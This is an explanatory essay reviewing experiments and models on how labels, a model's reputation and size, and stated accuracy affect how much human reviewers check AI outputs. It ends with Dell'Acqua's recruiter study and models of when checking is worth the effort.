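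Their conclusion that the effect is robust to negative descriptions goes somewhat too far. On a seven-point question about overall performance, people who had read the good description were just under half a point more favourable to the AI, and the experiment was too small to show whether this was chance. The researchers then gave the bad description to 90 people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who could continue regardless expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to understand the description expected only about three more, which was indistinguishable from none, although they still thought the AI would make them somewhat faster and better overall. This suggests that a warning about an AI system can work, at least partly, if people understand it.

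Participants in the letter experiment also did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds rather than 611 and answering correctly 90.1% of the time rather than 89.4%. If belief in the AI had caused this, people who doubted that the AI existed should have gained less, but Kloft and colleagues found no such pattern. Any self-fulfilling effect was tiny and concerned people's own work rather than an AI's.

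### When praise helps and when it backfires

A flattering description of an AI system can raise or lower people's later ratings of it. Ratings rise through assimilation, in which people interpret what they see in line with what they expected. They can fall through contrast, in which people judge a performance by how far it differs from their expectations, because praise sets a standard that the system may not meet. A middling answer from a famous model could therefore seem either better or more disappointing than the same answer from an unknown model.

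*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested these competing predictions with a travel chatbot that was secretly a person. Participants read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or they read no comparison. Raters in an earlier test had placed the toddler and the teenager low in competence and the other two high. The researchers hired customer-support workers to answer questions about flights and hotels as the bot, and did not tell them what each participant had read. The first study had 140 participants, and the table gives their average ratings on five-point scales.

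| Competence implied by the metaphor | Usability expected | Usability after use | Intention to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| High | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

People expected the least from the bot when it was described modestly, but later rated it highest under that description. In a second study, people's intention to adopt the bot fell quickly as the metaphor used to describe it implied more competence. A third study found that before trying a bot, people were more attracted to one presented as competent and warm. A company that markets its model as an expert may therefore attract more first-time users but keep fewer of them.

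Khadpe and colleagues attribute the result to contrast, and suggest that people forgive fewer mistakes when they expect competence. The ratings support only a weaker version of this, because on average both groups found the bot more usable than they had expected, by about 1.6 points with low-competence metaphors and 0.5 with high-competence ones. The researchers also claim assimilation for warmth, but ratings of the bot's warmth after use did not differ significantly between warm metaphors (3.64) and cold ones (3.50).

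An accuracy rate sets a more precise standard than a metaphor. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy could make people rely on it more. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that trust depended on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the observed accuracy. This suggests that experience can correct a misleading claim. But people can observe accuracy only if they learn which answers were right, and an overseer who rarely learns this has little to go on besides the stated figure.

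Whether assimilation or contrast is stronger probably depends on how easily people can see what a system has achieved. Khadpe's participants could tell whether the bot had found them a hotel with a spa, whereas nobody in the sham-AI experiments could see how well they would have done without the supposed help. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Michalco and colleagues that produced both effects with computer games. Favourable reviews led players to rate a game more highly if it lived up to them, and especially harshly if it did not.

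If this explanation is right, a competence cue influences judgement most when errors are hard to see, as in the tax example. A plausible but wrong answer will seldom look bad enough to contradict the model's reputation, so the reputation is more likely to make the answer look good.

### Labels on advice

Most experiments that put different labels on the same text compare an AI label with a human one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, reports that people are often more skeptical of a text when it has the AI label. But in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants who believed AI was involved thought less of the text's creator and judged the text itself no differently.

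Different sources usually write in different styles. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the source label and the style separately. They prepared three versions of financial advice with the same main facts, figures and recommendation. One was neutral and analytical like an AI assistant's, one measured and principled like a certified planner's, and one chatty and anecdotal like an online forum's. They then showed the advice to 285 American adults with the correct label, a wrong label or no label.

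Style had broader effects than labels. Controlling for the label, participants rated expert-style advice a third of a standard deviation higher than AI-style advice on a combined measure of readability, reasoning and fit to the situation. Compared with no label, an expert label raised the same measure by about a fifth of a standard deviation and the perceived knowledge of the source by slightly more. An AI label did not significantly change either. The versions were not perfectly matched, since independent annotators found possibly important extra information in five of the eight scenarios, mostly in the forum versions.

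Another paper, apparently on the same participants, looks more closely at mismatched labels. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) reports that putting an expert label on AI-style advice raised ratings of its overall quality by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no label. Participants also distinguished most between styles when the advice carried an AI label. The researchers suggest that an AI label makes people more vigilant, while an expert label encourages deference.

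That would link labels directly to scrutiny, but the evidence is indirect. This part of the analysis was descriptive, and participants could only rate the advice, not check it.

Economist Writing Every Day's *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023) describes an experiment that did measure checking. Participants judged the accuracy of text written by people or by ChatGPT, and could give up part of a possible bonus for a fact-check that would remove any doubt. Paying therefore made sense only when they were unsure. Telling participants who had written the text led them to buy more fact-checks, though they were equally skeptical of people and ChatGPT.

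General messages about AI can also affect what people accept. Chen and colleagues made three short videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. In one study of 470 people, those who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities, such as intentions or memory, to the models. In a second study, 604 people used a model's responses to find factual information. Watching the machine video made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent responses.

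This is closer to over-reliance than a trust rating is, because an answer that contradicts itself gives the reader a reason to doubt it. But the machine video also explained how language models generate text, so it may have taught viewers to notice bad answers rather than lowered their opinion of the model.

### Swapping one model's name for another's

Overseers often compare one AI model with another, but none of these label experiments tested that comparison. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which some labels on literary passages named GPT-4, but the alternative was a human author, so the effect of the name cannot be separated from the effect of the word "AI".

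The closest test with people is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), in which 162 Americans each used one of six GPT and Claude models. Beforehand, participants saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they would use, a third saw one for a better model from the same family, and a third saw one for a worse model. For example, a person using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

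The page affected first impressions. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, participants whose model was oversold rated it 5.46 before using it, and those whose model was undersold rated it 4.79 (d = 0.66). The groups differed less in how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be (d = 0.43). After participants worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms, the two groups' impressions were closer together.

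Morabito and colleagues say that the gap did not fully close. The tests they report with that claim cover the gap before use and the amount of change, so it is unclear how confident we should be that a gap remained. The description did not affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

Changes in participants' impressions were also unrelated to the quality of their work. They were related to whether the model had met participants' expectations and whether participants had become more confident while using it. Participants could hardly have based their impressions on how well an acronym scored, because GPT-5 scored the work for the researchers and the procedure did not include telling participants their scores between tasks.

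In the acronym task, participants in the oversold group submitted work about twice as close to the model's own wording as those in the undersold group, with average similarities of 0.32 and 0.17. This looks like deference, but the difference may come partly from the models rather than the descriptions, because the two groups used different models. A model can only be oversold if there is a better one in its family, so two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model and none had the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. Comparing people who used the same model after seeing different pages would be a fairer test.

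In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 British participants two chatbots, both called Gregale and both running on GPT-4o mini. One was labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three. When participants saw only the stars, 5% chose the three-star version, but 39% did when a label also presented it as more energy-efficient. Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied with their chatbot than those who chose the five-star version (median scores of 5.33 and 6.00). They also rated its quality lower, although they wrote about as many prompts.

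These participants chose their own chatbot, so people who were harder to impress may have been more likely to pick the efficient one. Klesel and Messer could have reduced this problem by comparing everyone who saw the energy labels with everyone who did not, because the labels were randomly assigned. But the labels changed the choice of only about a third of participants. Even if the stars caused the whole difference in satisfaction, average satisfaction would differ by only about 0.2 points between people who saw the labels and people who did not, and a sample of 365 might be too small to detect that.

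Researchers have swapped names more thoroughly when the judges are AI models. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude assess 30 blog posts with true labels, false labels and no labels. Changing the labels moved votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, with Claude's name generally helping a post and Gemini's hurting it. These results are poor evidence about people, who have learned about these models in other ways.

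No experiment described here has run the central test, which would randomly assign different providers' names or model sizes to identical answers and measure how often people checked them. This test would be fairly easy to design. The experimenter could take answers with known errors, randomly attribute each answer to a famous or an obscure model, and let participants pay for fact-checks. If participants bought fewer checks for answers attributed to the famous model, its name would have reduced verification. If they also approved more of the errors in those answers, the name would have increased over-reliance.

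Detecting a small effect would require many decisions. In the computer-based experiments on human partners, status changed deference by only about three percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a change of that size from around 50% would require about 4,400 independent decisions per name. A ten-point effect would require only about 400 per name, so a modest study could at least show whether names strongly affect checking.

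### Hiding the model's identity

If names do distort review, an organisation could hide them from its overseers. Such blinding also removes cues like the provider's reputation and the model's size and price. It would also correct the uneven checking in the earlier example, where two models each got 10 answers in 100 wrong. If the overseer made the same 55 checks at random among the 200 unlabelled answers, they would on average check about 27 from each model and find nearly three errors from each. When the names were revealed, the two models would correctly appear equally accurate.

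Hiding a model's name from reviewers can also hide useful information. If the obscure model were wrong three times as often, checking both models equally would waste effort on the better one. An organisation could instead hide the names on only a random sample of answers, use that sample to estimate each model's error rate, and divide the remaining checks accordingly.

Blinding also leaves the model's habits in place, and software can recognise these from very little output. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. From these selections alone, a simple classifier identified the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Zatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, reports that a single response is enough to identify the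 system that made a brand recommendation. Zatuchin has a commercial interest in the subject, having founded a company that sells measurements of how brands appear in AI answers.

People may find this harder. Three annotators recognised the intended style of Kapadia and colleagues' unlabelled advice in 91.7% of their judgements, but the researchers had deliberately made the styles different. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), participants could not tell human text from AI text, though they preferred whichever text was labelled human. An overseer who reads output from the same few models every day would have much more practice than either group, and might start to recognise them.

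A model's writing style can affect how competent it seems, even to an overseer who does not recognise the model. In Kapadia and colleagues' study, participants who saw unlabelled advice preferred the expert-style version to the AI-style version on eight of ten measures, by up to 0.6 standard deviations, although both made the same recommendation. Hiding model names could therefore help a weak model that writes like an experienced professional, because seeing its name might have led the overseer to look more closely. Rewriting every answer in a uniform style before review would reduce this advantage, but it could also introduce errors or remove signs of hesitation that would have led the overseer to check.

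## Model size and the spread of a judgement of competence across tasks

Hiding a model's name or size helps only if overseers would otherwise misuse that information, and they may not. A larger or better-known model is usually more accurate, so an overseer who checks its answers less often could be reasoning soundly. The Air Force sergeants had no such justification, since military rank has no known bearing on judging rectangles. We need evidence that the overseer's reduced checking leads to mistakes before we can call it a status bias.

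An overseer could give model size too much weight, rely on it for tasks where it does not predict accuracy, or keep relying on it after seeing how the model performs. Researchers can test for each mistake by comparing people's expectations of a model with how often it is right.

### How well size predicts accuracy

Developers usually state a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, the scores of nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose with their parameter counts (r = 0.82). This correlation is strong, but with only nine models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. There were exceptions to the pattern. A DeepSeek model outscored three models that each had a trillion parameters, although it had only about half as many. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points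 higher than its predecessor, which is the same size, because of further training.

Model size predicts some abilities better than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that model size explains about 80% of the variation in factual knowledge but only about half of the variation in linguistic competence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94% on a set of difficult mathematics problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge on which larger models remain well ahead.

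Model size may not predict performance at all on some checking tasks. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), scores did not rise consistently with size on any task. Of the 12 models that checked figures, the four with perfect scores were between 17 and 38 gigabytes, and all five models above 60 gigabytes did worse.

Knowledge of what a model of a given size can do also goes out of date. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. An overseer who learned to distrust small models a year ago may now be checking them too much.

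A bigger problem is that size helps to rank models, but an overseer deciding how much to check needs to know how often a model is wrong. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, larger models usually beat smaller ones. On two of the easiest tasks, large models scored about 0.87 and the smallest between 0.57 and 0.70. On one of the hardest, large models scored about 0.29 and the smallest about 0.15. An overseer who checked less because the model was large would miss far more errors on the hard task than on the easy ones.

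### The cost of overrating a large model

Checking a larger model less can be the best policy, as Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show with a mathematical model. A worker has a fixed amount of time, C, to spend on projects. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends a time t reviewing and correcting the result. The AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the logarithm of its size and α is how much size helps on this kind of task. If the AI fails, the worker fixes the result with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is therefore:

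R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects. If the worker knows α, the best review time falls as the AI gets larger and reaches zero once αs is at least ln(1 + t₀).

Qi and Wang then suppose that the worker knows the AI's size but overestimates α. The table applies their formula to a worker who has 100 units of time, needs one unit to set up each project, and thinks α is 2.3 times its true value.

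| AI's success rate alone | Worker's estimate of that rate | Successful projects if the worker knew the true rate | Successful projects given the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 14% | 29% | 34 | 33 |
| 26% | 50% | 37 | 26 |

With the larger AI, the worker stops reviewing altogether, starts 100 projects and succeeds at 26. The worker would have done better with the smaller AI or with none. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox, and prove that it occurs whenever the worker overestimates α by enough. Underestimating α does less damage in their model, because output still rises with the AI's size, though more slowly.

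They had no new data, so their result shows the harm that overrating large models would do but doesn't measure how much people overrate them. They do give reasons to expect such mistakes to last. A model's performance varies between tasks, new models appear every few months, and people often learn whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice.

### From one answer to the next question

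Nobody can try a model on every question, so people look at some of its answers and guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call how people make this guess the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses and did not name any model, so reputation could not affect the estimates.

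For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when the estimates would change. Its average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect what people thought of a model's arithmetic. So people don't automatically treat one success as proof of general ability, and they seem to generalize more readily from failures.

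When people do generalize, a more capable model can leave them worse off. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may reasonably trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks it equal numbers of questions in each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model makes no errors if the user gives it only arithmetic.

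The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious.

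The evidence that people trust wrong answers more when they come from larger models is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. By a rough calculation, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers a 63% chance of being right and Alpaca's a 61% chance. That difference is based on only 500 pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The scores are better evidence that people trust wrong answers from models of every size.

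People may generalize badly about AI because they rely on what they know about other people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems and found that a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, and they raised their opinion of it more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

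In another experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants who had worked with a humanlike AI chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those whose AI had been presented as a black box. After each decision, participants learned only whether their choice was right. Anyone who always picked the AI never saw that people were better at the easy problems, so their belief in the AI could sustain itself.

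Neither experiment shows whether people generalize more from an AI's abilities than from a person's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

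Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the true scores after every set still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person at the end. They also expected the AI's abilities on the four topics to be more closely related than a person's, although the true relationships were similar.

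This result is the closest in this section to evidence of a diffuse status characteristic, a trait that people take as a sign of ability at most things. But the participants compared AI with people, not a large model with a small one. All four topics were trivia, so the result may not extend to tasks that differ more from one another.

### Wrong answers where there used to be none

Errors may also become harder to notice as a model improves. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting data. They sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and avoidance, which included refusals and text that did not answer the question.

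Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and avoids 40, while a large one answers 70 correctly, gets 25 wrong and avoids 5. The large model is more accurate overall but leaves the overseer with more than twice as many errors to find. The overseer can easily spot a failure to answer, but may not be able to tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one.

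Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. The participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people find difficult. This was rare at only a few levels of difficulty, mainly among easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. The researchers report these mistakes by question difficulty, not model size, so the experiment doesn't show whether people miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

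Vafa and Zhou tested models that are now several generations old, and neither group tested reasoning models, so newer models may fail on different tasks. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, models from different families made identical mistakes. An overseer who saw only the easier questions would have little warning of these errors, and asking a second model might not reveal them.

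A model can also do well on one attempt and fail on the next. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test in which twelve models each carried out educational assessment tasks three times. Several were flawless on the attempts they finished but failed completely on at least one other. An overseer who saw only a good attempt would have overestimated such a model even on the same task.

### One assistant, three tasks

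In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what happens when people move between tasks with the same AI. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order, with ten trials of each. On each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each trial and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

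Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as experience carrying over, but some people may be more optimistic about AI on every task. Participants who were more inclined to trust automation did start with higher expectations. When the researchers looked only at changes within the same person, the link nearly disappeared (0.4 points for every 10, not statistically significant). That estimate is probably too low, because someone who starts the second task with high expectations also tends to finish it with high expectations.

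The AI's actual accuracy is a better guide, because the tasks came in random order. Each extra point of accuracy on the previous task raised the next starting expectation by about 0.09 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% right expected its accuracy on the next task to be only about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% right.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. If models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, success at one task is some evidence of competence at another. Whether 5 points is too much depends on how closely a model's abilities are related across tasks, which participants had no way of knowing.

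There is clearer evidence that people learned too slowly within each task. The researchers asked participants in advance how they would change their estimate after one right or one wrong answer, and used this to calculate how far their estimate should move on each trial under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For someone who begins with an estimate of 70% and gives it the weight of nine earlier observations, one wrong answer should lower the estimate by 7 points. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which would be 3.6 points in this example.

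People may learn especially slowly from an AI's record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher past success rate changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human.

The carryover between tasks resembles the sequencing assumption of status characteristics theory, that people add to the impression they already have. But Biswas's participants carried over something they had observed, whereas a famous name could raise expectations before anyone has seen the model's work. Both might influence an overseer using a famous model.

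Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt confident in themselves. This fits the theory's claim that deference depends on the gap between the two expectations. However, participants decided before seeing the AI's answer and could not check it, so the experiment measured reliance but not verification.

### Counting the errors that pass

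Suppose a model is 95% accurate on task A and 70% accurate on task B. A reviewer who has seen only the model's work on A checks a random fifth of its outputs, and does the same when the model starts on B. Assume that the reviewer catches and corrects every error in the outputs they check, and that the rest go through unchanged. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs from each task.

| | Task A | Task B |
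|---|---|---|
| Errors produced | 50 | 300 |
| Errors caught in 200 checks | 10 | 60 |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 240 |

The reviewer expects 40 errors to pass on B, but 240 do. To keep the number to 40, they would have to check about 867 outputs instead of 200. If they checked 200 and missed half of the errors in them, 270 would pass.

An attentive reviewer who made random checks would soon notice the problem. If B's true accuracy is 70%, the first 20 checks should find about six errors, compared with about one for a model with 95% accuracy. The chance of finding no more than one error on B is below 1%.

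A reviewer who learns slowly would still be too optimistic. Suppose they treat their experience of A as equal to 20 observations of B. After 20 checks and six errors, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate of the model's accuracy on B from 95% to 82.5%. If they moved only about half as far, as Biswas's participants did, their estimate would fall only to about 89%.

Their estimate would keep falling as they checked more outputs. But a reviewer who had stopped checking because they were satisfied with the model's work on A would pass all 300 errors on B. Without ground-truth feedback, they would have no reason to suspect that the model was worse at B.

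## Recruiters who were told how accurate their AI was

The reviewer in that example stopped checking because the model's earlier work had been good. An overseer might also stop because someone told them how accurate the model is. In his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how telling professional recruiters their AI's accuracy affects their effort.

### The experiment

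Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online freelancing platform and gave each 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, and the software recorded their clicks and time. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

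He randomly assigned them to work with a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. The instructions included the AI's true accuracy. The perfect AI reported the correct answer. The other two were real algorithms from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the same numeracy scores. One was the best entry and the other a blend of two middling ones.

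Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, and received ground-truth feedback after each of these. Dell'Acqua analysed the last 32, on which they received no feedback. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained. The figures in the table are his estimated effects added to the averages for the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
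|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. But the table gives little support for the suggestion in the paper's title that the better AI made people less attentive than they would otherwise have been. Recruiters with the 85% AI took almost as long as those with no AI. Most of the gap arose because the 75% AI made recruiters slower than those with no AI, by ten seconds, or by about nine when Dell'Acqua also adjusted for experience and initial accuracy.

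It is also unclear what recruiters with the weaker AI did with the extra time. Each click uncovered more of the application, so clicks are the closest measure of verification, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked. Recruiters with the weaker AI may have thought harder about much the same information, or needed time to decide what to do when they disagreed with a doubtful recommendation. The extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the 32 applications to 7.8 in the second.

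### Did the weaker AI produce better decisions?

Recruiters with the 75% AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on the 10-point score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. A correct decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, and a wrong one made with extreme confidence scores 1. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher, a difference at the edge of significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with the extra adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

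Most of that advantage must have come from recruiters' confidence rather than better choices. Turning one decision in a hundred from wrong to right can raise the average score by at most 0.09 points, because the scale runs from 1 to 10. The other 0.12 points or more must reflect recruiters being surer when they were right or less sure when they were wrong, which is useful in a reviewer but does not put better candidates through to interview.

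Every group with an AI did better on average than the group without one, although the improvement for the 85% AI was too small to distinguish from chance. The table contradicts a popular account by Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had always followed it. Their changes lowered accuracy to about 74%. In 100 applications, this AI makes 15 mistakes. Recruiters disagreed with it on 26 applications and made 74 correct decisions, which means that they corrected about 8 of its mistakes and replaced about 18 of its correct answers with wrong ones. They accepted the other 7 or so mistakes, so over-reliance accounts for less than a third of this group's errors. Even recruiters who had been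 told that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overruled it on 15% of applications.

The same arithmetic gives a strange result for the weaker AI. Its users disagreed with it on 47 applications in 100 and finished with 75 correct, so they would have had to correct 24 of its 25 mistakes while spoiling 23 of its right answers. They were right only 72% of the time without help, so they are unlikely to have caught nearly every mistake. Two judges who were right 72% and 75% of the time would agree on about 61% of cases if their errors were unrelated, which is more than the 53% in the table. Either the agreement figure is too low or it measures something narrower than the final decision.

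Dell'Acqua concludes that the weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters. It raised scores by 0.29 points on the 10-point scale for those with more recruiting experience and by 0.12 for those with less. This would fit the idea that how much people defer to an AI depends on how they rate themselves as well as the AI, but the estimate for less experienced recruiters is so imprecise that the two groups may not have differed.

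He also estimates that recruiters scored lower because they followed the better AI more often. This estimate assumes that the choice of AI affected accuracy only by changing how often recruiters followed its advice. That assumption is hard to accept because the two AIs also gave advice of different quality.

### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua had predicted the result with a simple model of a rational reviewer. The AI gives each candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable, a score s between 0 and 1, and its precision a determines how informative the score is. Suitable candidates receive scores with density as^(a−1), so high scores are more common for them. The density for unsuitable candidates is the mirror image, a(1−s)^(a−1). When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the AI provides no information. As a grows, scores approach 1 for suitable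 candidates and 0 for unsuitable ones.

Suppose half of all candidates are suitable. After seeing the score, the reviewer's probability that a candidate is suitable is:

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The reviewer can then follow the AI or check, which always gives the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking subtracts C from that. Following the AI leads to an error with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is smaller, so checking is worthwhile only when that probability is greater than C. The reviewer therefore checks when P is between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI.

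If C = 0.2 and a = 2, the formula for P reduces to s, so the reviewer checks whenever the score is between 0.2 and 0.8. A suitable candidate scores below x with probability x^a, so 0.2² = 4% of suitable candidates score below 0.2 and are wrongly rejected without a check, while 1 − 0.8² = 36% score above 0.8 and are rightly accepted without one. The figures for unsuitable candidates are the same by symmetry, so 40% of all cases go unchecked and 4% end in error.

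For other values of a, the reviewer checks scores from 1 − s to s, where s/(1−s) = 4^(1/(a−1)). The table repeats the calculation for four AIs, and its figures come from the model, not from the recruiters' behaviour.

| Precision a | AI right on its own | Cases left unchecked | Errors by AI and reviewer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 74% | 3.7% |
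| 5 | 97% | 94% | 1.2% |

Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result is that errors first rise as the AI improves, because the reviewer checks fewer cases, and then fall, because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The reviewer knows exactly how good the AI is and accepts some errors because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth to them. Their employer may value a correct decision more than they do, and would then want them to check more.

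In the model, whether an 85% accurate AI leads to more errors than a 75% accurate one depends on C, the effort of checking. With C = 0.2, the error rates are almost the same, at 4.1% for the 85% AI and 4.0% for the 75% AI. The more accurate AI leads to more errors with C = 0.1 (1.6% against 1.0%) but fewer with C = 0.3 (7.1% against 9.0%). Nobody knows what C was for the recruiters, so the model would have been compatible with either AI leading to fewer errors.

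The model fits the experiment poorly in two other ways. In the model, a reviewer without AI checks everything and makes no mistakes, but the recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time and did worst of all. Dell'Acqua notes that perfect checking is a simplifying assumption, and that without it a sufficiently good AI would be better than none. The model also implies that an AI can only reduce effort, because a reviewer without one already checks everything, but the weaker AI increased the time recruiters spent by half.

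### Models with partial checking

The rise in errors also depends on checking being all or nothing. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model reviewers who can gather as much or as little information as they like, with the effort depending on how much uncertainty the information removes. They prove that when there are only two possible truths, such as suitable or unsuitable, AI advice never makes a rational reviewer's decisions worse on average. Roughly, such a reviewer investigates until they are sure enough to act. If they don't investigate because of the advice, it has already made them at least that sure.

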